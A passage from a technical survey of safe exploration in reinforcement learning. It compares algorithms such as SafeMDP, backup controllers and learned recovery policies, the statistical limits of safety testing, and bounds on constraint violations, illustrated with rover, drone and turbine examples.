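| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even under the strictest requirement in the table, the rover learned more than twice as much as it did with no restriction. At a level of 1.0, the rover could not explore at all. A constraint based on the averaged world without the penalty did as badly as no constraint, even at a level of 0.98.

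These figures come from one site, with a single result for each level, so they are weak evidence about how learning depends on δ. They show that being able to return can help exploration as well as safety. But the best result in the table allows a 30% risk of stranding the rover, which few operators would accept.

δ-safety also doesn't rule out damage that leaves the robot able to drive home. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework can include a limit on the chance of leaving a safe set, but someone has to supply that set.

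### Growing a safe set with exits

Turchetta and colleagues' SafeMDP algorithm learns the safe set instead. It extends SafeOpt to an MDP with known, deterministic transitions and an unknown safety value for each state. The learner may visit only states in a set S. Each round, SafeMDP adds a state to S only if the Lipschitz constant and the measurements made in S certify it as safe, the learner can reach it from S in one action, and the learner can then return to S through certified states.

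The algorithm finds the returnable states by working backward from S. It adds every certified state that has an action leading into S, then every certified state that has an action leading into the enlarged set, and repeats until there are no more states to add.

Suppose S contains the robot's dock A and a nearby spot B. A ramp leads from B down to C, where the robot can only drive on to D, and a lift at D goes back up to B. If the measurements certify C but not D, the robot must stay off the ramp, even though C is safe and one step away, because the only way back from C is through D. Once they certify D too, the backward search finds that the robot can return to S in one step from D and in two from C. C then joins the set, but D can't join until the next round because it is two steps from B.

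The initial set must have a safe path between any two of its states. Turchetta and colleagues prove that every expansion of the set preserves this property, so SafeMDP in effect builds an ergodic region and confines the learner to it. The learner can then go to whichever state it expects to be most informative, without risking a dead end. With high probability, it never enters an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements it has certified every state that it could safely reach with measurements of a given accuracy. The bound limits the number of measurements, not steps, and the learner may need many steps between measurements.

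The test again used Martian terrain, this time 120 by 70 metres in squares of one metre. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold was a more cautious 25. In 525 rounds SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. Two variants each dropped one of its requirements:

- Without returnability, the rover quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target.
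- Without the safety threshold, it crossed the rim of the crater and eventually tried to climb a slope that was too steep. Its transition model treated Mars as flat, so the model contained a way back from everywhere.

The second failure shows how much the return check depends on the safety values. If the map models movement exactly but has no information about slopes, the check certifies return routes that the rover cannot drive. The experiment also used a constant confidence factor of 2 instead of the theorem's much larger one, so the guarantee does not apply to it, even though it recorded no safety violations.

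### Return without a map

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the transition model is known. It also needs no separate safety value, because it defines a state as safe if the learner can confidently return from it to the seed set. It still assumes that the learner knows how to travel between states in the seed set and how quickly the result of an action can change with the state and the action.

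If action a′ in state s′ led to s″, then action a in state s must lead to a state within a distance of

L_s·d(s, s′) + L_a·d(a, a′)

of s″, where L_s and L_a are the two Lipschitz constants. Each past observation gives one such ball, and the true outcome lies where all the balls overlap. A state joins the safe set if, for some action, the entire overlap lies inside the set.

Suppose a robot moves along a line and its safe set includes all positions from 0 to 1.2. It has observed that a certain jump takes it from 2 to 1. With L_s = 1.4, the same jump from 2.1 lands between 0.86 and 1.14, so 2.1 is safe. From 2.2 the jump could land at 1.28, outside this interval, so the robot needs another observation before it can certify 2.2.

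This guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability, if the transitions are deterministic and the Lipschitz constants are not too small, but the safe set grows slowly. Bıyık and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated robots that jump along a line. On muddy ground, an explorer that acted at random got stuck after a few jumps, while their algorithm kept expanding the safe set. On hilly ground, none of the methods they compared certified the largest possible safe set within 600 actions. The algorithm has to explore the entire boundary of the safe set, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

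A greedy version, which chose actions by how much they were expected to enlarge the set immediately, did worse. On the hills it expanded the set far on one side, then stayed near that edge for the rest of the 2,000-action run and hardly explored the other side. Being able to return does not ensure that a learner will go back to where it has more to learn.

### Cheaper estimates and slippery floors

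*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents CoLSAFE-MDP, which keeps SafeMDP's seed set, known deterministic transitions and return check but replaces the Gaussian process. It estimates a state's safety value as a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ of that state. A new measurement changes only the averages of nearby states, so the time per update doesn't grow with the amount of data, whereas the time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

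The error bound for this average is a constant Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks with more data. With the experiments' values of L = 0.08 and λ = 1, an estimate must exceed the threshold by at least 0.16 to certify a state at a distance of 1. On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without a violation, while a Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and entered one unsafe state. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm expands more cautiously and needs more iterations, which matters if limiting a rover's steps is more important than saving computing time.

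Their only stated assumption about the seed is that each of its states is safe. But the bound on exploration time includes the length of the longest shortest path between any two certified states. If the seed were two safe regions with no safe route between them, that length would be infinite. The theorem therefore still requires a connected seed, which SafeMDP assumes explicitly.

Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, relax the assumption of deterministic transitions. Their robot may skid, but it knows the probability of each outcome. For a finite number of states, the algorithm changes two of SafeMDP's checks:

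- **Return.** The learner must have a way of acting that never leaves the certified states and brings it back to the safe set with probability 1, although the journey may take any number of steps.
- **Arrival.** When the learner heads for a new state, every state where it might end up instead must also be certified and returnable.

If each attempt to get back has at least a 35% chance of success, the probability that 20 attempts all fail is at most about 0.02%. This calculation works because the learner knows the probabilities and each skid is independent of the last. The same reasoning failed in the kerb example because one unknown fact decided every attempt.

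Shinde and colleagues ran 80 simulated trials in which the robot moved as intended 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. The robot reached its goal in every trial without violating the constraint. A version that planned as if the robot never slid reached the goal in 35% of trials and violated the constraint in the other 65%.

The version for continuous states drops the return check, because the sets become too hard to compute, and keeps only a probabilistic arrival check. Over 425 runs, the robot reached its goal in 70% and violated the constraint in 7%. In the remaining 23% it did neither, as expected of a learner that can get stuck. One variant narrows its confidence intervals by 1% whenever it runs out of targets. This let the robot escape some dead ends at greater risk, raising the success rate to 88% and the violation rate to 10%.

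Another version controls a robot arm that must push past bottles without tipping them over. It computes a safe region for each bottle and keeps the arm where all the regions overlap. Because the bottles move when the arm pushes them, the overlap can shrink and cut off the arm's way back.

| Method | What the learner knows about movement | Way back from a new state |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A belief over possible environments | Exists with probability δ, for each plan |
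| SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP | Exact, deterministic transitions | A path through certified states |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Lipschitz constants and paths within the seed | Certain, for every outcome consistent with the data |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, finite states | Exact transition probabilities | Through certified states, with probability 1 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, continuous states | The average and spread of each move | None required |

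### When someone else provides the way back

SafeOpt needs no return check because each trial starts afresh. When a drone is tuning its controller, for example, someone or something has to return it to its starting position after every flight. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) lists the need for such resets as a limitation of earlier work on quadrotors. The paper's method learns a system's dynamics while keeping the system stable, but its exploration theorem contains a similar assumption.

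The method starts with a policy that stabilises the system near a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright. It uses a Lyapunov function v(x), which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the policy lowers v at every step from all states in the region v(x) ≤ c, the system never leaves the region and eventually settles at the target. The learner may try another action if the upper confidence bound on v at the next state is at most c. With c = 1, for example, it may go from a state with v = 0.6 to one where v is predicted to be 0.8 ± 0.15. The stabilising policy can then return the system to the target. As the model improves, the learner updates the policy and enlarges the region.

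To learn efficiently, Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm measures the state and action in the safe region whose outcome is most uncertain. They note that this rule "implicitly assumes" that the exploration policy can reach every state in the region. The stabilising policy does not ensure this, because it only moves the system towards the target. A simulator can set a pendulum to any angle and speed before each measurement, but someone would have to hold a real pendulum at the chosen angle and release it at the chosen speed each time. Without manual resets, the system remains safe but may never visit the states that need measuring, so the guarantee of full exploration no longer holds.

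MASE, from Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: A Generalized Formulation and Algorithms*, makes the strongest assumption of this kind and states it openly. The learner has an emergency stop that takes it from any state to the initial state with probability 1. At each step, it considers an action safe if

μ(s, a) + Γ(s, a) ≤ b,

where μ is the estimated cost, Γ is the uncertainty and b is the current limit. If no action passes, the learner uses the stop and begins a new episode.

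MASE also penalizes the action that led to the stop, so that the learner avoids such situations. The penalty is c/Γ, where c is a constant and Γ is now the smallest uncertainty among the actions available afterward. With c = 1, the penalty is 2 when Γ = 0.5 and 100 when Γ = 0.01. Early stops, many of which are probably unnecessary, therefore receive small penalties because uncertainty is still high. MASE recalculates old penalties as its estimates improve. In grid worlds and in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, MASE violated no constraints during training.

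With this stop, every state is recoverable. The learner only has to judge whether its next action would violate the constraint, because no state can commit it to a later violation. A robot heading for the ledge too fast to brake would reappear at its dock. A slow robot with an attentive worker beside it comes close to having such a stop, but a van travelling at 10 metres per second does not. A real stop also takes time, and the van would have to satisfy the constraint while it slowed down.

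Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues consider the assumption natural where a person can step in, but accept that human help may be too expensive in hazardous places. They suggest the agent could learn a policy for returning to the start by itself, and leave this to future work.

Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *Back to Base*, instead use a model to compute whether the learner can return. Their safety filter lets the learner explore during an episode but ensures that it avoids all unsafe states and ends in a chosen region. For each moment, the filter uses the set of states from which the learner can still do both, even under the worst disturbance within known limits. The filter changes an action only if it would take the system out of this set, and then makes the smallest correction that keeps the system inside.

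Suppose a drone flies at 5 metres per second and may face a headwind of up to 1 metre per second. It must be within 120 metres of its charging station when 30 seconds of battery remain, and within 40 metres when 10 seconds remain. Its permitted area shrinks as the episode goes on because it must reach a particular place by a deadline. Under the recoverable sets of a fixed backup controller, the drone could instead land anywhere safe and wait there.

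Begzadić and colleagues used the filter to train a learner on a simulated cart-pole, and each episode ended in a state from which the next could safely begin. The method needs no worker to reset the system between episodes, but it does need a model of the dynamics and a bound on the disturbances. The calculation also becomes very demanding for systems with many state variables.

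## Where safe policies and backup controllers come from in practice

Each algorithm described so far takes something as given, such as a seed, a policy, a way back to safety or a model. In practice, somebody has to find it first, often on the machine that the learner must not damage. The available methods rarely remove this assumption, and most replace trust in a controller with trust in a dataset, a simulator or a model.

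### A controller that already runs the machine

Many power stations and factories already have a controller, because they ran long before reinforcement learning was an option. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) suggest using this existing controller as the backup, provided that it acts safely.

Their example is a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel means more power, but it also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step the controller can raise or lower the fuel level f by 0.05 or leave it unchanged. The humming level h is then multiplied by 2f, so it grows when f is above 0.5 and shrinks when f is below 0.5. The reward rises with fuel and falls with humming, and a reward below −1 counts as damage.

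When f = 0.9 and h = 1, the reward is 3.2, so nothing looks wrong. But even if the controller cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming reaches 8.9 on the sixth step and the reward drops to −1.65. Hans and colleagues call such a state supercritical, because no policy can rule out damage from there.

The existing controller in the simulation raised the fuel if f was at most 0.4 and lowered it otherwise. The learner tried a new action only if it predicted that every later reward would stay above the threshold with this controller in charge. It explored a large part of the state space without damage.

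Several deployed systems have a backup controller. In what control engineers call the Simplex architecture, a complicated controller runs the machine and a simple, trusted one takes over when a monitor detects danger. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) counts this design among the ideas behind shielding. When Google let a learned system control the cooling of some of its data centres in 2018, operators could switch back to the usual rule-based controls at any time. On F-16 fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares it with a terrain map and takes over from the pilot at the last moment when the manoeuvre would still work. This backup depends on engineers' knowledge of the aircraft and on the accuracy of the map.

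An existing controller has an operating record, which is better evidence of safety than a designer's opinion. But the record covers only the states that controller reaches, and a learner may hand control to it in other states. The crawling policy, for example, performed well only when it started from the dock.

### Backups learned from recorded data

If the plant has no safe controller, Hans and colleagues learn a backup from records of its operation. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable because it maximises the sum of rewards. It prefers a policy that earns 10, 10 and −5 to one that earns 1, 1 and 1, although the first damages the turbine. They therefore maximise the lowest reward still to come:

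Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min{ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

Q(s, a) is the worst reward that can follow action a in state s if the backup then chooses its actions as well as possible. For the two policies above, the worst rewards are −5 and 1, so the backup chooses the second.

They learned a backup for the simulated turbine from a teacher's run of 324 steps. Exploration was again safe but covered a smaller area, because the backup was weaker and the learner rejected actions earlier than necessary. The smaller area did little harm to the final result. One learning algorithm found a policy whose average reward matched the optimum of 1.166 from either set of exploration data.

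The method's main weakness is that the minimum over s′ can include only outcomes that appear in the records. This does not show up in the simulated turbine, which is deterministic. If a valve sticks once in 10,000 steps, a record of 324 steps has about a 3% chance of containing such a failure, and without one the computed worst case is too favourable. The teacher must also act safely while making the recording, so the method still needs a safe controller, if only briefly.

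Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, learned the dynamics from recorded data instead. For each of four simulated tasks, they collected 8,000 steps from a simple controller that performed badly but kept the system stable. A machine running at 50 steps per second would produce that much data in less than three minutes. They then trained five neural networks to predict the next state and its uncertainty.

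Their safety filter, X-MPSC, works like the predictive filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger, but each plan has to be safe according to all five networks. If the filter finds no such plan for N steps in a row, where N is the number of steps in a plan, it starts penalizing plans that violate the constraints instead of ruling them out.

X-MPSC violated the constraints much less than the other learning methods in most tasks, but without further knowledge it still violated them sometimes. Adding a physical model whose parameters were wrong by 20% reduced violations about tenfold. The filter usually failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but the worst case, on a two-joint robot arm, was about 39%.

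The recordings come from a cautious controller, so they cover only a small region. Gronauer and colleagues acknowledge that a network can be accurate only where it has data, which makes their assumption of an accurate model very strong. The proof also requires every state in which a plan may end to be safe under the backup controller. In practice, the filter accepts any end state that lies between states where it previously found a plan, and those in-between states are not guaranteed to be safe. X-MPSC thus shifts the assumption to the controller that made the recordings and then to the networks trained on them. SOOPER's prior policy from ten minutes of recorded driving also depends on how well the recording covers the situations the learner will meet.

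### Parameters tuned by hand

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, the drone started with both of its feedback gains at −0.4. It was stable with these gains but responded poorly when told to move one metre, and lower gains would have made it unstable. Starting from these gains, a version of SafeOpt made 30 five-second test flights without choosing an unsafe setting. The first few tests used gains close to the initial ones. An ordinary search that begins where uncertainty is highest would have started with both gains at 0.1, which makes the drone unstable.

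The experiment takes the starting gains as given. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), a longer paper on the same drone, says that safe but poor starting parameters often come from a simulation or domain knowledge, and that manual tuning can itself be dangerous because the engineer has to choose safe settings. Somebody had to work out, by flying, simulating or calculating, that −0.4 was stable and that lower values were not. When the starting gains are tuned by hand, a person does the first part of the exploration without the algorithm's guarantees.

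The engineer also has to judge how smoothly performance varies with the controller gains. Before the first flight, Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could make a large difference to performance, and they kept that assumption fixed. Estimating the smoothness during the search would have made the confidence intervals unreliable, because the algorithm chooses its own data.

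They used intervals of two standard deviations, and they note that a constant like this roughly limits the risk of each test, not of the whole series. A normally distributed quantity falls more than two standard deviations below its mean 2.3% of the time, so thirty independent tests right at this limit would have about a 50% chance of at least one failure. The drone had no failures, which suggests that most of its tests were well inside the limit.

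A hand-tuned seed also applies only to the conditions it was tuned in. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended their method to different flying speeds, and for each speed the drone flies at, their theorem requires at least one setting already certified as safe. Measurements at one speed can certify settings at another if the model links the two speeds closely enough. Otherwise the engineer has to supply another seed.

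### Policies trained in a simulator

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) present SaGui, short for "safe guide". They first train a policy called the guide in simulation, where a robot can fall without harm. The guide is trained without information about the robot's eventual task. It learns to move as far as possible at each step while keeping its expected cost within a limit. When the real task begins, the guide helps a second policy, the student, learn it safely.

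Their theorem states that a policy that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real task. The proof takes one line:

real cost = simulated cost ≤ simulator's limit ≤ real limit.

The equality is an assumption that holds only if the simulator reproduces the expected cost of every policy exactly, and the theorem does not account for any error. Yang, Simão and colleagues acknowledge that if the costs or the robot's movements differ, the guide may give no useful information about safety.

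A rough bound shows how accurate a simulator would have to be. Suppose that at every step its transition probabilities differ from the real ones by at most ε, in the sense that no event's probability changes by more than ε. After t steps, the probability of being in any set of states can be off by up to tε. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected cost of an episode of H steps can therefore be off by up to

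ε·(0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = ε·H(H − 1)/2.

For the parcel robot's episodes of 100 steps, the bound is 4,950ε. If the crawling policy has a cost of 0.2 in the simulator and the real budget is 1, the error must not exceed 0.8, so ε can be at most 0.00016. The bound covers the worst case, and a policy that stays far from the ledge can remain within the budget despite much larger errors. But few simulators come with a measured ε.

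Yang, Simão and colleagues tested SaGui in three Safety Gym environments, with ten random seeds each. Both the training environment and the "real" task were simulations with the same safety dynamics, so the experiments did not test transfer from a simulator to a physical machine.

In one comparison, the learner started from a policy pre-trained under the cost limit and adjusted it to the new task with a standard algorithm, but this did not keep the learner safe. A safe initial policy protects a learner only while the learner follows it or can return to it, and ordinary updates soon turn it into a different policy.

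SaGui keeps the guide unchanged. In the version that worked best, the student acts until the first unsafe event in an episode, and then the guide acts until the episode ends. This version kept the average cost within the limit throughout training in all three environments. However, the limit allowed some unsafe events per episode, and the guide does nothing to prevent the first one, even if it is a robot falling from a ledge.

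### Safe sets computed from an imperfect model

An engineer with a rough model can calculate where the learner is safe instead of looking for a safe controller. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses a model that lists several possible next states for each action. Its method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), searches for a feasible zone, a closed set of safe states and actions like the seed that Roderick and colleagues require.

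SEE finds the largest feasible zone under the current model and collects data throughout that zone. It then uses the data and a Lipschitz constant, as Bıyık and colleagues do, to rule out possible outcomes elsewhere, which makes the model more accurate. A more accurate model allows a larger zone, which provides more data, so SEE repeats these steps until neither the model nor the zone can improve.

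The calculation finds a safe action for every state in the zone, and these actions serve as the backup. This works only if the model's list always includes the true next state, the Lipschitz constant is not too small, and the first zone is not empty. SEE also assumes deterministic dynamics.

Yang, Zheng and Li tested these requirements on an object that moves along a line, with 41 positions, 31 speeds and five possible pushes. The model could be wrong by up to two units, except in a small region around rest, where it was exact. The true Lipschitz constant was 1.73.

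| Radius of the exact patch (states, actions) | Assumed Lipschitz constant | Share of the true feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.73 | 0.04% |
| 1, 1 | 1.73 | 0.44% |
| 2, 1 | 1.73 | 100% |
| 2, 1 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 2, 1 | 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2, 1 | 2.50 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the constant by 10% slowed exploration but still let it cover everything, while overestimating it by 16% stopped it almost completely. Yang, Zheng and Li advise starting with a high value and lowering it until exploration works, without going below the true value. But a user who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop, and setting the value too low can lead to certifying unsafe actions. On a simulated pendulum, SEE found only 52% of the true zone with the default settings, and 10% when the initial model was less accurate.

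In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) allow random transitions. They look for a set of states where some policy can keep the system for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume a linear MDP, in which the transition probabilities are linear combinations of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights.

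Their algorithm works backward from the last step. At each stage it estimates the probability of remaining in the set from then on, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and keeps the best action. It then removes states whose final estimate is below 1 − ε. Staying in the smaller set may be harder, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until there are no more states to remove.

The result is only a candidate, because the algorithm chose it using the same data that suggest it is safe. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect a second dataset from fresh resets, use it only to check the candidate, and let the learner use the larger safe set only if the candidate passes. This is stricter than what most experiments do, and it requires someone or something to reset the system.

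It also requires a starting set with actions that keep the system inside it with probability at least 1 − ε per step. With ε = 0.01, this guarantees only a 37% chance of staying in the set for 100 steps. An engineer has to provide this first set and the features, though data can then enlarge the set. SEE and the method for linear MDPs do not need a complete safe policy, but they still depend on a small safe set and on a model assumption that covers everything outside it.

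### Backup policies that learn during training

The remaining option is to train the backup alongside the main policy. Recovery RL, which Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains one policy for the task and another to steer the system away from danger. The second policy takes over when a learned estimate of the risk is too high. Recovery RL learns its initial risk estimate from recorded data, but Yang, Zheng and Li object that such data are often scarce for dangerous tasks and may not cover the states that matter.

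Goodall and Belardinelli raise a different objection, that Recovery RL estimates the risk of continuing with both policies, including the task policy's future mistakes. It may therefore block an action from which the recovery policy could easily have rescued the system. Their algorithm, RECREG, checks actions much as their Gaussian-process shield does. It lets the learner take an action only if the probability of a violation, with the backup in control from the next step, is below the allowed risk ε_t. The backup meanwhile learns to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

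RECREG has three modes, and each needs something different before its guarantee applies:

- **Exact.** The transition probabilities are known, so the algorithm can compute the best backup before training. The guarantee applies from the first step.
- **Model-based.** The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting. The guarantee applies once it has enough visits to every pair of a state and an action.
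- **Model-free.** The algorithm estimates the risk directly. The guarantee applies only in the limit, when learning has converged.

The guarantee for the model-based mode requires on the order of (H/ε′)²·S·log(SA/δ) visits to each state-action pair, where H is the number of steps within which the danger of an action must become apparent and ε′ is smaller than the risk allowed per step. For the parcel robot, with 50 states and 3 actions, H = 20, δ = 0.01 and a total allowed risk of 1% over 100 steps, this is about 19 trillion visits per pair, ignoring constant factors. The pairs include driving towards the ledge at full speed, so the guarantee begins only after the robot has tried every dangerous action many times.

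Even with an exact model, the theorem assumes that the backup's violation probability is below ε from every starting state. If the risks ε_t add up to no more than ε, the theorem's bound on the violation probability for the whole run is also ε, but the actual probability can be up to twice that. For example, let ε = 1%, spread evenly over 100 steps, and suppose the robot starts where even the backup has a 0.9% chance of an immediate fall, and otherwise reaches safe ground. The filter blocks the learner at the first step, so the backup takes this risk. The learner can then take a risk of just under 0.01% at each of the other 99 steps, which brings the total to about 1.9%.

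In experiments on small simulated environments, RECREG reached its required safety level in almost all cases, but it sometimes fell short when there were many states. Goodall and Belardinelli measured safety over the final 100 episodes of training, averaged over ten seeds. This tests the finished backup reasonably well but leaves out the early episodes, when an untrained backup is most likely to fail. RLBUS avoids this problem by keeping a hand-designed backup available while the new one learns, but someone has to design that backup. Learning a backup from scratch removes the assumption only if designers can accept violations early in training, for instance in a simulator.

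### What test runs can show

Whatever its origin, a controller needs testing, and a short calculation gives the most that a clean record can prove. Suppose that each run has the same unknown probability p of a violation and that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

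The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The table also shows the testing time, assuming each run of the parcel robot takes one minute, including the walk back to its dock.

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 30 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 days |
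| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 weeks |

The first row applies to much of the experimental evidence on safe exploration, because researchers often repeat training with only five random seeds. If all five training runs are free of violations, the chance of a violation in the next one could still be as high as 45%. Each run contains many episodes, but the policy changes between them, so they are not repeated tests of the same controller. A learned backup has the same problem, because each update produces a new controller and tests of earlier versions no longer count.

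A limit on expected cost needs a different calculation. OptPess-LP must be told the expected cost c⁰ of its safe policy, and an engineer might estimate this by averaging over n episodes. If an episode can cost anything from 0 to 100, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper limit of

measured average + 100·√(3/(2n)).

If the measured average cost is 0.2, showing that the expected cost is below 1 takes about 23,000 episodes, because rare accidents can dominate the average. A skid that happens in one episode out of 125 and has a cost of 100 adds 0.8 to the expected cost, and a short test would probably miss it. Bounds that use the measured variance can reduce the number of episodes, but they cannot rule out an accident too rare to have appeared in the data.

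These limits apply only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the platform floor is wet on 1% of working days and the crawling policy always fails on a wet floor. Testing the policy once on each of 300 randomly chosen days has a 95% chance of revealing the problem, while doing all 300 runs on one dry afternoon has no chance of revealing it. For a backup controller, the tests must also start from the states in which the learner will hand over control.

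Choosing between controllers weakens the evidence further. Suppose an engineer tries 100 controllers, each of which fails in 10% of runs, and tests each one 30 times. Each controller has a 4% chance of passing without a failure, so about four of them will. The engineer might pick one of these and wrongly conclude from its 30 successful runs that its failure rate is below 9.5%. To get a valid limit, the engineer has to test the chosen controller again and ignore the runs that led to its selection. Hashimoto and colleagues require fresh data for the same reason before they let a learner use a larger safe set.

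## Unavoidable and limited violations when no safe policy is known

Sometimes there is no controller to test, no recorded data to learn from and no model good enough to compute a safe set. No algorithm can then guarantee safety from the first step and still learn well. Researchers instead prove bounds on how often, or by how much, the learner breaks the constraint before it has enough data to avoid doing so.

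### The route the robot never tries

The simplest case is a bandit problem, an MDP with one state and one-step episodes. In each round the learner picks one of several actions, known as arms, and observes a noisy reward and cost. Suppose the parcel robot can leave its dock by an old route or a new one, and its expected cost per trip must not exceed 0.1. The old route earns nothing and has a known cost of 0.1. The new route earns 1 per trip, and its cost is either 0 (the good world) or 0.5 (the bad world).

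If the robot takes the new route with probability p, its expected cost in the bad world is

(1 − p)·0.1 + p·0.5 = 0.1 + 0.4p,

which is over the budget for any p above zero. A learner that must be safe in both worlds with probability at least 1 − δ is therefore stuck:

1. In the bad world, it must keep p = 0 in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. As long as p = 0, it sees only data from the old route, which look the same in both worlds. It therefore also keeps p = 0 throughout in the good world, with the same probability.
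3. In the good world, the best policy always takes the new route. The learner's expected regret over T trips is at least (1 − δ)·T.

With δ = 0.01, the robot loses at least 9,900 units over 10,000 trips. Unlike in "Heaven or Hell", it could return to the old route after one trip, but in the bad world that trip would already be a violation. The lower bound for small seeds uses the same reasoning.

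A safety margin lets the robot try the new route. If the old route has a cost of 0.02 and no route can have a cost above 1, the robot can take the new route with probability 0.08/0.98, or about 8%, and stay within the budget of 0.1 even in the worst case. It soon learns the new route's cost. This works only because the constraint applies to the average over the robot's random choice. If the robot must never take a route that might be harmful, it can't try the new one, however large the margin on the old route.

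A learner with two untested arms cannot guarantee a safe first move. Suppose one arm has a cost of 0 and the other has a cost of 1, and the learner doesn't know which is which. To keep its expected cost within a budget of 0.1 in both cases, it would have to pick each arm with a probability of at most 0.1, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* that, for tree-shaped decision problems such as games, any algorithm that meets the cost threshold in every round with high probability has linear regret in general. Their slides show how this depends on the margin λ of the known strategy. Regret is of order T when λ = 0, as for the robot's old route, and at best of order √T/λ when λ > 0. If the total violation only has to grow more slowly than T, both regret and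 violation can be of order √T, whatever the margin.

In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) cite this theorem to justify giving their safe algorithm a strictly safe policy and that policy's cost. They consider this realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) likewise holds that safety in every round is possible only if a strictly safe strategy exists and is known.

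### Two ways to add up violations

Once an algorithm may break the constraint, its guarantee depends on how the theorem counts violations. Let v_k be the expected cost of the policy in episode k minus the budget, so that v_k is negative for a cautious policy. Papers use two totals:

- **Net violation:** max(0, v₁ + … + v_K). Cautious episodes cancel harmful ones.
- **Positive violation:** max(0, v₁) + … + max(0, v_K). Only harmful episodes count.

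Suppose the parcel robot has a budget of 1 per episode and alternates between a reckless policy with a cost of 1.5 and a timid one with a cost of 0.5. After 1,000 episodes, its positive violation is 250, but its net violation is 0 because the timid episodes cancel out the reckless ones. As Stradi and colleagues put it, avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. Recent work such as *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) therefore uses the positive total.

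### Bounded net violation

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* pairs OptPess-LP, which needs a known safe policy, with a second algorithm that does not. OptPess-PrimalDual keeps a tally λ of how far its estimated costs have exceeded a tightened budget, τ − ε. In each episode it does the following:

1. **Estimate optimistically.** It raises the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions and lowers their estimated cost. OptPess-LP would raise the cost instead.
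2. **Put a price on cost.** It runs the policy with the highest estimated reward minus λ/η times the estimated cost. In episode k, η = (τ − c⁰)·H·√k, where H is the episode length and c⁰ is the cost of some strictly safe policy.
3. **Update the tally.** The new value is max(0, λ + estimated cost − (τ − ε)), so overspending makes cost more expensive in the next episode.

The tightening ε shrinks roughly like 1/√k. Early on, it is so large that no policy could meet the tightened budget, so the algorithm penalizes cost instead of enforcing a strict limit. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, a margin of 1 and δ = 0.01, ε starts at about 133,000, while an episode's total cost is at most 10.

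In the proof, the tightening eventually outweighs the learner's errors. Let X = H²·√(S³AK·log(K/δ′)), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and δ′ is a scaled-down δ. Over K episodes, the errors in the estimated costs add up to at most about 8X, while the values of ε add up to about 10X. The remaining 2X covers the growth of the tally. The net violation therefore stays below a constant however long the run lasts, with probability at least 1 − δ.

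That constant can be enormous. Its leading term is

H·H⁴S³A/(τ − c⁰)²,

which is 4×10⁸ for the same example, before constants and logarithms. Since an episode can exceed the budget by at most 10, even the worst possible policy would need 40 million episodes to accumulate this much violation. OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm, has a violation bound of H²·√(S³AK), which grows with K but is smaller than the constant bound for the first 4 billion episodes.

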